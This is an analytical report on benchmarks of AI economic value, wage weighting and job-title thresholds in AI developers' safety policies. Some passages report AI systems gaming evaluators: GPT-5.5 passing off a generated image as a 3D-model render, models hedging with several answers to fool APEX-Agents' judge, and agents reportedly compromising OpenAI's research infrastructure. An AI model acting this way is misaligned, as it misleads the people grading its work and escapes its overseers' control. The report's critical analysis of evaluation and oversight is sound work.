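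The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time. The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects. However, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the evaluators would have wrongly rejected more than twice as many successes as they found for the best agent in 2025.

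### From 6 projects to 51

The scores below come from the Center for AI Safety and the leaderboards of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
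| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (best in late 2026) | 21.3% | 51 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says that evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22, so the later figure of 15.8% implies that it passed three of them.

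Scale Labs publishes no margins of error for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1% to 5% for Manus, 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 17% to 27% for Opus 5.5. The rise since 2025 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only one project, which could be.

The agents also got more time, money and tools. In 2025 the standard limits were one hour and $30 per project, and the average attempt cost $2.34. In July 2026 the agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and more than 30 professional programs for jobs such as 3D modelling and video editing. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent acted as a demanding client, and the first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the money ran out.

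Some of the improvement must come from these changes. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that the first round had underestimated the models. But they report that the developers had lengthened the time limit and added software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though with three times the budget. Better models probably account for much of the rise. Running one of the 2025 models with the 2026 tools would show more clearly how much.

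The larger budgets matter for the cost condition. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, since most attempts fail, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Its actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the cap high enough that most projects would finish below it. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings, "autoflation", leaves out the cost of failed attempts. When an agent fails, they charge the client only for the freelancer.

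### Why an AI judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its pass rate on four older models matched the human one, about 3%. On two newer models, its pass rates were more than twice those of human evaluators. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

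One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what an automated judge can miss. The brief asked for images of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered it with a crude, untextured 3D model. To notice that the picture didn't come from the model, a judge has to open the model in the proper software and inspect its geometry, and AI agents are still poor at operating such software. The AI critic may have made the problem worse, because an agent that revises its work until an AI reviewer approves it learns what AI reviewers overlook.

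### Long projects were no harder

METR's time horizon depends on the finding that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. In the Remote Labor Index, the success rates of the July models stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Each model had only 15 to 38 successes, too few to rule out a gentle decline but enough to rule out one like that in METR's data. If success rates fell as they do on METR's curve for OpenAI's o3, a model that succeeded on 40% of two-hour tasks would succeed on only about 6% of 30-hour ones.

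The most likely reason is that the index mixes very different kinds of work. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but models still can't do it, while a digital illustration that takes a person hours may take a model minutes. Length can predict difficulty within software engineering but still not help to compare an illustration with a transcription. The freelancers also reported their own times, and 16% of the projects have no reported time.

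### Why the same models do well on GDPval

Part of the gap between GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and its 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index comes from the kind of work each one tests. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing delivered as office documents, while the index excludes content writing and consists mostly of projects that produce visual or audio work.

The index also requires agents to complete whole projects. One brief for an apartment redesign calls for three bathroom designs with at least three images each, six furniture layouts, lighting and wiring plans, and the underlying design files. As with Epoch's rubrics, an agent can get most parts right and still almost never complete a whole project.

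The acceptance rule also differs. GDPval's graders say which piece of work they prefer, so a model can win with a report that no client would accept, as long as the human's is worse. This difference probably mattered little in 2025, because the agents' failures were glaring enough to lose under either rule. About 36% of their deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and one agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. The choice of rule will matter more as agents stop making such mistakes.

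Another benchmark helps to separate these explanations. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, had investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers write 480 tasks of one or two hours each. The agent has to find what it needs among about 166 files, many of them irrelevant, and an AI judge checks its answer against an average of four criteria. Missing one criterion fails the task. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, 23.0% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. APEX-Agents involves no animation or 3D modelling and its tasks are short, so a strict rule and a messy set of files can evidently pull a score down a long way by themselves. (The task writers could also test drafts on leading models and make them harder, which lowers the score further.)

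APEX-Agents later had its own problem with automated judging. In July 2026 its developers at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects, discovered that models were giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The judge checked only whether the right answer was included, so models could raise their scores by hedging. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes clearer tasks and a new judge that gives such responses zero. The best score is now 84.2%, by Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the increase from 24.0% at launch overstates the models' progress.

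Brand and Burnham compared all three benchmarks in February 2026 and found that in each, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, whereas people at work spend much of their time finding out what the client wants and responding to comments. The tasks also leave out a company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham conclude that near-perfect scores would not mean AI could take over these professions. They expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Their objection about missing company context applies least to the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often start with little more than a brief.

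### Counting projects and counting dollars

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. Mazeika and colleagues also report the dollars each agent would have earned, and the two measures can rank agents differently. In 2025, Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 and GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180. In general,

$$\frac{\text{share of dollars}}{\text{share of projects}} = \frac{\text{average price of the completed projects}}{\text{average price of all the projects}}$$

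so the two shares differ whenever an agent does better on cheap work than on expensive work, or the reverse.

In February 2025, OpenAI researchers published SWE-Lancer, an earlier software engineering test, which Mazeika and colleagues cite. It consists of freelance programming jobs with payouts that total $1 million, and a model's main score is the total payout for the jobs it completes. That score is useful for estimating how much of clients' spending AI could capture, but a count of completed jobs is a better guide to how many clients could use it.

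Dollar scores can depend on very few projects. The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index cost $22,500, about 16% of the total value. An agent that completed only that project would score 16% by value and 0.4% by count. The cheaper half of the projects, at $200 or less each, are probably worth less combined than that one. Any dollar score for the index should come with a second figure that leaves out the largest project.

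Prices also go out of date. The freelancers reported what they earned at the time, mostly within the past five years, and the index does not adjust for inflation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Old prices keep the score comparable from year to year, but they may give too much weight to work that AI has since made cheap. If the prices were updated, an agent's share of the dollars could fall because AI had become good at the work.

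## Weighting tasks by wages

The Remote Labor Index can weight projects by price because a client paid for each one separately. Most work isn't priced separately. A firm pays a bookkeeper a monthly salary, and no invoice shows how much of it was for reconciling accounts. Weighting all paid work by its cost therefore requires dividing each occupation's pay among its tasks.

### Building the measure

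A wage-weighted score multiplies three numbers for every task: the occupation's share of the national wage bill, the task's share of working time in that occupation, and 1 or 0 for whether the AI system passes. In symbols,

$$V = \sum_{o} \frac{L_o\,y_o}{\sum_k L_k\,y_k} \sum_{t} h_{ot}\,p_{ot}$$

where $L_o$ is the number of people in occupation $o$, $y_o$ is their average pay, $h_{ot}$ is the share of their time that task $t$ takes and $p_{ot}$ is the pass indicator. The sum over $k$ is the wage bill of all occupations together.

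Suppose an economy has 1,000 bookkeepers earning $50,000 a year and 200 lawyers earning $150,000. The bookkeepers earn 62.5% of the wage bill and the lawyers 37.5%. A system that passes tasks that take up half of the bookkeepers' time and a fifth of the lawyers' gets a wage-weighted score of 39%. Weighting by headcount would give 45%, because the system does better at the lower-paid occupation.

In the United States, the numbers for $L_o$ and $y_o$ come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a government survey of employers. Patwardhan and colleagues used it to calculate total wages for 831 occupations. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so freelancers like those in the Remote Labor Index get no weight in the calculation. A wage bill requires the mean wage, but many researchers use the median, which is usually lower because a few people in an occupation earn far more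 than the rest. In *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), switching from median to mean wages raised the estimated value of one model's work by 15%.

The list of tasks comes from O\*NET, which has 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026). Estimating $h_{ot}$ is the weak step because O\*NET's *Task Ratings*, which covers 911 occupations, rates each task's importance, relevance and frequency but doesn't record how many hours it takes or what employers pay for it.

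Task frequency is a poor substitute for hours worked. A bookkeeper who spends five minutes on the post every working day spends less than two hours a month on it, while closing the accounts once a month might take 16 hours. The post gets the higher frequency rating even though closing the accounts takes about nine times as long.

Researchers fill the gap in different ways. In January 2026, Anthropic weighted tasks by their importance within the job. For an estimate published two months earlier, it had asked its model Claude to guess how workers divide their time. Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. Anthropic calls these shares only approximate. It did test Claude on the related task of estimating how long software jobs took from their titles and descriptions. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation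 of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, but Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones. If it makes the same mistake with time shares, big tasks get too little weight. In the invented bookkeeping job, supplier disputes account for half of the pay. If Claude estimated their share at 30%, the other tasks would appear to make up 70%, enough to meet the threshold.

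The formula also values every hour of a job at the same wage. If a surgeon spends a quarter of her time on paperwork, the formula assigns a quarter of her pay to it, even though a clerk would do it for much less. That value is right if she would spend the freed hours operating, but far too high if the hospital has no more patients for her.

### Why economists weight by cost

Economists use cost shares because these turn a saving on one task into a saving for the whole economy. If a task accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the same output costs 0.2% less. Adding up such savings gives

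$$\Delta \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i\,k_i = S\,\bar{k}$$

where $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of total cost, $k_i$ is the fraction of that cost saved, $S$ is the combined share of the affected tasks and $\bar{k}$ is the average saving on them. TFP, or total factor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. This is a version of a result known as Hulten's theorem.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses wage weights to estimate AI's effect on productivity over ten years. It takes about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, as exposed to AI, and assumes that employers would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of the total. Experiments with AI assistants suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving on an affected task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity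 gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

The theorem assumes that the changes are small, because large ones alter the cost shares. It also assumes that markets are efficient, so that the pay for an hour of work equals what the hour adds to output.

Anthropic applied the same theorem to a sample of 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated that AI cut the time for the tasks in them by about 80%. Anthropic counted the gain on tasks outside the sample as zero and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years. It calculated that AI would add 1.8% a year to labour productivity and 1.08% a year to TFP, and the TFP figure is about sixteen times Acemoglu's.

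*AI Economics* (2026) puts Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates into one formula and attributes the whole gap between them to the assumed time saving per task. But adoption must matter too, because Acemoglu counts only 23% of the exposed tasks while Anthropic assumes universal use. That difference alone accounts for a factor of about four.

Neither set of inputs is convincing now. Acemoglu's 27% comes from trials of much older models, and his 23% from a study of computer vision. Anthropic's 80% leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's answers after the conversation. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, of 14% to 56%, and in some cases a loss of time. According to a vendor's summary, Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, Anthropic later cut its estimate from 1.8 points to about 1.0 to account for tasks on which Claude fails.

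A more basic objection is that the formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out the value of work that nobody does yet. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum essay, contrasts Acemoglu's result with the immense effects that many other academic economists predict. Anthropic accepts that its own version omits faster scientific research and the reorganisation of firms, which has historically produced the largest gains for individual companies.

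### How benchmarks use the weights

GDPval uses wages to choose its occupations and to put a dollar value on each task, but its win rate counts every task equally. Workers in the 44 occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues chose earn a combined $3 trillion a year, and each occupation supplies the same number of tasks. Three of the 44 are health occupations with 3.9 million workers, and two are protective service occupations with 190,000, but all five count equally in the score.

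Zeinali and colleagues corrected for this when they used the 220 public tasks to measure how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. They weighted each sector by its share of GDP and divided that weight among the sector's occupations by employment. They rejected wage-bill weights, which would have counted wages twice, because they had already valued each task at the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage. Under wage-bill weights, if equal numbers of lawyers and clerks worked equal hours and lawyers earned three times as much, a lawyer's task would count nine times as much as a clerk's.

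Weighting by GDP also produces odd results, because a sector's output includes rents and profits as well as pay. The two occupations in personal care and service, which include concierges, have 350,000 workers and a weight of 3.9%. The health occupations have eleven times as many workers but a weight of 6.1%, so each concierge counts about seven times as much as each nurse.

The reweighting hardly changes the success rate, however. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, won or tied 58% of its comparisons with the GDP weights, calculated from its results in each group of occupations. Weighting the groups by their number of occupations gives about 57%, and by employment about 56%. The reason is general. For $n$ tasks,

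$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i = \bar{p} + n\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, p)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the simple average and $\mathrm{Cov}(w,p)$ is the covariance between weights and passes. Weights matter only if the system does systematically better or worse on the heavily weighted tasks. GLM 5.2 did well in management, which gained weight, but badly in office support, which gained some too. With only five tasks per occupation and an AI judge, none of these percentages is precise.

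The weights matter more for benchmarks that concentrate on one field. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used language models to match tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with O\*NET's occupations. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives figures for three groups:

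| Occupation group | Benchmark examples | Workers (millions) | Total pay ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 | 564 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 | 870 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 | 1,326 |

Suppose a system passes 60% of the computing tasks, 30% of the office tasks and 10% of the management tasks. It scores 50% if every example counts equally, 28% if the groups are weighted by employment, and 27% if they are weighted by pay. Most of the drop comes from no longer counting every example equally, and choosing between employment and pay makes little difference here. That choice could matter for another system, because office support is the largest group by employment and management is the largest by pay.

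Some of the published shares don't agree. Wang and colleagues put computing at 7.6% of US employment, but 5.2 million workers would be closer to the 3.5% that Wan and colleagues give. Wang and colleagues also put management at 1.4% of 19,179 mapped examples, but 676 examples would be 3.5%. On any of these figures, the benchmarks underrepresent management, although 88% of its work is digital. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. They also concede that programming skill could speed up many other kinds of work.

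### Exposure and performance

Readers can mistake a wage-weighted figure for a test result even when no test was run. The Iceberg Index, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimates the wage value of the work that AI can technically do. Fortune (2025) reported the index's main result, 11.7% of US wage value or about $1.2 trillion in pay, under a headline about AI replacing workers.

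The index measures exposure, meaning whether AI could technically be used for a task, not how well it performs. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) counts a skill as automatable "if tools exist that language models can use" for the relevant tasks. MIT describes the result as technical exposure, not a forecast of adoption or job losses. Fortune wrote that the study covers jobs in which AI costs no more than people, but the definition sets no standard for cost or quality. In the formula, the index replaces $p_{ot}$ with a judgement about what existing tools could do.

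Estimates of exposure depend heavily on who or what makes that judgement. Wan and colleagues had a language model play the worker, break each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each. By this method, in 46.6% of occupations AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks. An older method, in which a model rates whole tasks against a list of AI capabilities, gives 68.7%. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the older method estimated a time saving of 80% to 100%. The simulation estimated no more than 25%, because a chatbot without access to the booking system can do little. The 46.6% and 68.7% figures are not weighted by wages, so they are not comparable with the 11.7%.

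Testing performance across the economy is much harder. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, started with 2,058 core tasks in business and finance, computing and management, but could turn only 149 (7%) into practical text-only exams. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79%. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, tested an agent with simulated software on 130 tasks from nine occupations, and it made about 60% of the required software calls correctly. They point out that people using AI for a task doesn't show that AI does it reliably, so usage records can't replace tests.

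Untested tasks leave a wide range of possible scores. If the tested tasks cover a share $c$ of the wage bill and the system passes a share $p$ of that, then

$$c\,p \;\le\; V \;\le\; c\,p + (1 - c)$$

If tests covered tasks worth 7% of pay and a model passed 70% of that share, its true score could be anywhere from 5% to 98%. Anthropic counts unseen tasks as zero, which is cautious, but the estimate can then rise just because people try Claude on more kinds of work.

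### Where wages mislead

Licensing is one reason wages can differ from the value of work. A licence that keeps people out of an occupation can raise the pay of those in it, whether or not they do better work. Farronato and colleagues found that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices for home repairs but not with better ratings. Chan and Chen found that clinicians' pay followed their profession far more closely than their productivity.

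Licensing distorts an occupation's wage weight less than the rise in pay suggests, because the weight depends on the wage bill, which is pay multiplied by the number of workers. If licensing raises pay by 15% and reduces employment by 10%, the wage bill grows by only 3.5%. If employment falls by more than 13%, the wage bill shrinks, and the licensed occupation gets too little weight. A benchmark that prices a task at hours times wages, as GDPval and *Joules-to-GDP* do, has no such offset and would overstate the value of the licensed task by the full 15%.

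Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Confirming that the right patient is on the operating table takes about a minute, so it has almost no wage weight. A system that passed everything else in the operation and failed that check would score more than 99%, but no hospital could let it work alone. Unpaid work has a weight of zero, even where paid work depends on it. An accountant whose children are looked after by their grandmother, unpaid, may have to stop working if the grandmother can't do it.

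Bottlenecks also limit the gain when AI does pass a task. In Anthropic's example, AI can help a home inspector write reports, but the inspector still has to travel to the house. Suppose an inspection takes four hours of travel and examination and two hours of writing, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 4.2 hours instead of six, so the inspector can do 43% more inspections. Writing falls from a third of the job to 5%, and making it ten times as fast again would save only 11 minutes.

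How the weights change depends on how easily buyers can use more of the task that has become cheaper. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma). In the standard model, if productivity on task $i$ rises by a factor $g_i$, its share of cost becomes

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i\,g_i^{\,\sigma-1}}{\sum_j s_j\,g_j^{\,\sigma-1}}$$

The table applies this to a task that starts at a third of all costs and becomes ten times as productive.

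| Substitution between tasks | Gain in overall productivity | Task's share of cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\sigma = 0$), as with inspections and reports | 43% | 5% |
| Moderate ($\sigma = 1$) | 115% | 33% |
| High ($\sigma = 2$) | 300% | 83% |

Anthropic adds up the logarithms of the time savings at the original weights, which is exact only when $\sigma$ is 1. When a job needs a fixed amount of each task, as an inspection does, this method greatly overstates the gain from large time savings. Anthropic quotes the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who wrote that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For small savings, the value of $\sigma$ hardly matters. A 10% cut in writing time raises the inspector's output by about 3.5% whether $\sigma$ is 0 or 1.

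Falling prices can make any score that uses up-to-date wage weights understate AI's progress. Suppose AI takes over tasks worth 30% of the wage bill, and those tasks drop out of the weights because employers stop paying people to do them. If AI later learns to do 30% of what remains, it can do 51% of the original work, but the score is still 30%. A policy with a 50% threshold might therefore never take effect. Fixing the weights to the wages of one stated year would avoid this, though the score would gradually stop reflecting what employers pay for.

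Despite these faults, there is a strong case for using wages as the default weight. They record what employers spend on nearly every kind of employee, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether nursing matters more than advertising. For some questions, the distortions aren't errors. An employer who replaces an overpaid worker saves the whole salary, including any part due to a licence. Wage weights are therefore a good measure of how much payroll AI could affect, but a weaker measure of how much it would benefit people.

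### The missing quality standard

A wage weight doesn't specify how good the work must be, so "AI can do half of all paid work, by value" has no definite meaning until somebody defines a passing standard. Broad benchmarks don't always define one either. Wan and colleagues' benchmark has queries for every O\*NET occupation, but an AI judge scores each model's answer by comparing it with that of an older model, o3-mini. Weighting those scores by pay would show how much of the economy a model handles better than o3-mini does.

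*Joules-to-GDP* shows how much the standard can matter when the weights stay the same. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2's work with that of experts working alone and that of other experts who had used AI. The model matched or beat the assisted experts about half as often as the unassisted ones. The assisted experts also took about 23% less time on average, so each success replaced less paid work. Together, these two differences cut the model's net value per unit of energy by 70%. The assisted experts had used Claude models from earlier in 2026, so professionals using today's tools would probably be even harder to match.

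## Job titles as thresholds in AI developers' policies

A job title seems to supply the quality standard that wage weights lack, because an AI system passes if it can do the work of someone with that title. Anthropic and OpenAI have both put such thresholds for AI research in the safety policies for their most capable models, since models that help build better models could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Crossing one of these thresholds can oblige a company to improve its security or stop development, so vague wording matters more in these policies than in a product announcement.

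### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crossed a threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft by non-government attackers, and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals nobody intended.

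Anthropic based a higher threshold on the speed of AI progress instead of a job. A model that caused two years' progress in one year would reach it, and would need protection against governments too. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train the best models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, that better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3. Together these give about 35-fold progress a year, so two years' progress would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

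In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level threshold. The model had passed most of the company's automated tests, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a "drop-in L4", meaning a replacement for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. Five first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

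METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that "Unlikely" was the lowest answer available and covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have looked like a unanimous no. METR adds that following up only the answers that implied more risk could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) also reports that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in any dangerous field.

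The five answers also suggest that job titles can be ambiguous thresholds, since some respondents had a different threshold in mind from the one Anthropic meant, even though they worked there. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that the threshold had been crossed was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required. That was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because an unnecessary report does little harm.

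### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets one threshold for AI research that models can cross in two ways. They cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI capabilities start to improve twice as fast and automated research is a plausible cause.

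Replacing everyone is a much higher bar than replacing a beginner. A model could take over every junior post and still miss the higher bar because it can't judge which projects deserve a year of work. METR's review had warned of a similar gap. If AI ran and analysed all the experiments while people only set the direction, progress could still speed up greatly. The second test covers that case.

Anthropic stresses that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase because researchers work faster. In a simple model with a fixed supply of computing power,

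$$v = u^{\alpha}$$

where $v$ is the speed of progress compared with having no AI tools, $u$ is how many times more productive the tools make researchers, and $\alpha$ is the weight of researchers' work in producing progress. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, they estimated a $u$ of about 4, while the company put $v$ below 2. Both can be right if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, researchers would have to become 5.7 times as productive to double the speed of progress.

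The staff estimates are shaky, and METR suspects they were too high. Estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, according to lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*.

The July revision also clarified that AI doesn't cross Anthropic's threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in research, because the existing trend might simply continue. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools restore the old rate, AI has doubled the pace of research without any visible acceleration. Anthropic admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

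Although the new threshold is more precise, what happens after a model crosses it is less certain. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now commits to delay only when it has a clear lead, or when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise it plans measures such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It must also get an outside review if it heavily redacts the public version of its risk report.

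### OpenAI's mid-career engineer

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, uses a job title to define a threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model can meet this threshold without replacing any engineer. Because the comparison year is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise as researchers get used to AI tools. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research scientist or a large, lasting increase in the speed of AI development.

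| Policy | Job-based test | Speed-based test | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two years' progress in one | Job test: security against non-state thieves and a written safety case. Speed test: security against governments too |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Job test: stronger security. Speed test: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
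| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all research scientists and engineers | Twice the previous rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work, with delay only in some competitive situations |

The restrictions that OpenAI described in September 2026 had other causes. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down part of its training system on July 20 after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On August 7, it further limited where staff could run its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to experiments with other models. A threshold that restricts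 one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

### The automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, OpenAI announced it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

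OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A system that fails at more than half of such tasks could still meet OpenAI's definition of an intern. OpenAI's intern works under human direction, while the 46% counts only work that the agents finished unaided. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September announcement had needed at least one human intervention. The definition also sets no success rate, so completing some tasks of a few days could be enough. Nobody has published the share of the same tasks that human interns would finish without help, so 46%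 could be better or worse than a real intern would manage.

The job title does reflect how OpenAI divides the work. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The task figures are more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate, because an agent that can watch a training run overnight may be no use for writing serving code.

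The average is harder to interpret because it depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. An equal split between monitoring and coding tasks would produce a success rate of 52%, while four monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise it to 68% with no improvement in the model. The rate can fall without the model getting worse if researchers trust the agents more and give them harder work. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to judge success, and in September it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

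By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and an agent that runs all day and fails still adds a full day to the total. The agents therefore did not necessarily do the work of three researchers.

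Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that OpenAI both chose the target and judged whether it had reached it, using its own definition and data. A company has a reason to interpret a job title generously when the title is a public goal like this one, and strictly when it is a safety threshold, since crossing a threshold brings burdens. A vague title allows either interpretation, which is a good argument for having outsiders apply it.

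### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's best-known threshold covers the whole economy. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. Most adults can't draft a patent or repair a lift, so outperforming a randomly chosen person at each job would be far easier than outperforming the people who do it for a living. Comparing the system with those workers makes more sense, because employers hire from that group, but it leaves open whether the system has to beat the median worker or the best. The charter also omits cost, so a system that did better work than people at ten times the price would qualify, though few employers would use it.

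"Economically valuable" suggests weighting work by pay, and "most" suggests more than half. The result then depends on whether physical work counts. If 45% of all pay went to work done on computers, a system that outperformed everyone at all of that work would score 100% if only computer work counted and 45% if physical work counted too. The charter makes no exception for physical work, so the natural reading gives 45%, which is less than the required half.

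For years, OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence that excluded AGI, so OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's rights by interpreting the word "most" in its charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to check than the charter's wording, but it measures commercial success, and a company could earn that much from a popular product that doesn't outperform people at most jobs.

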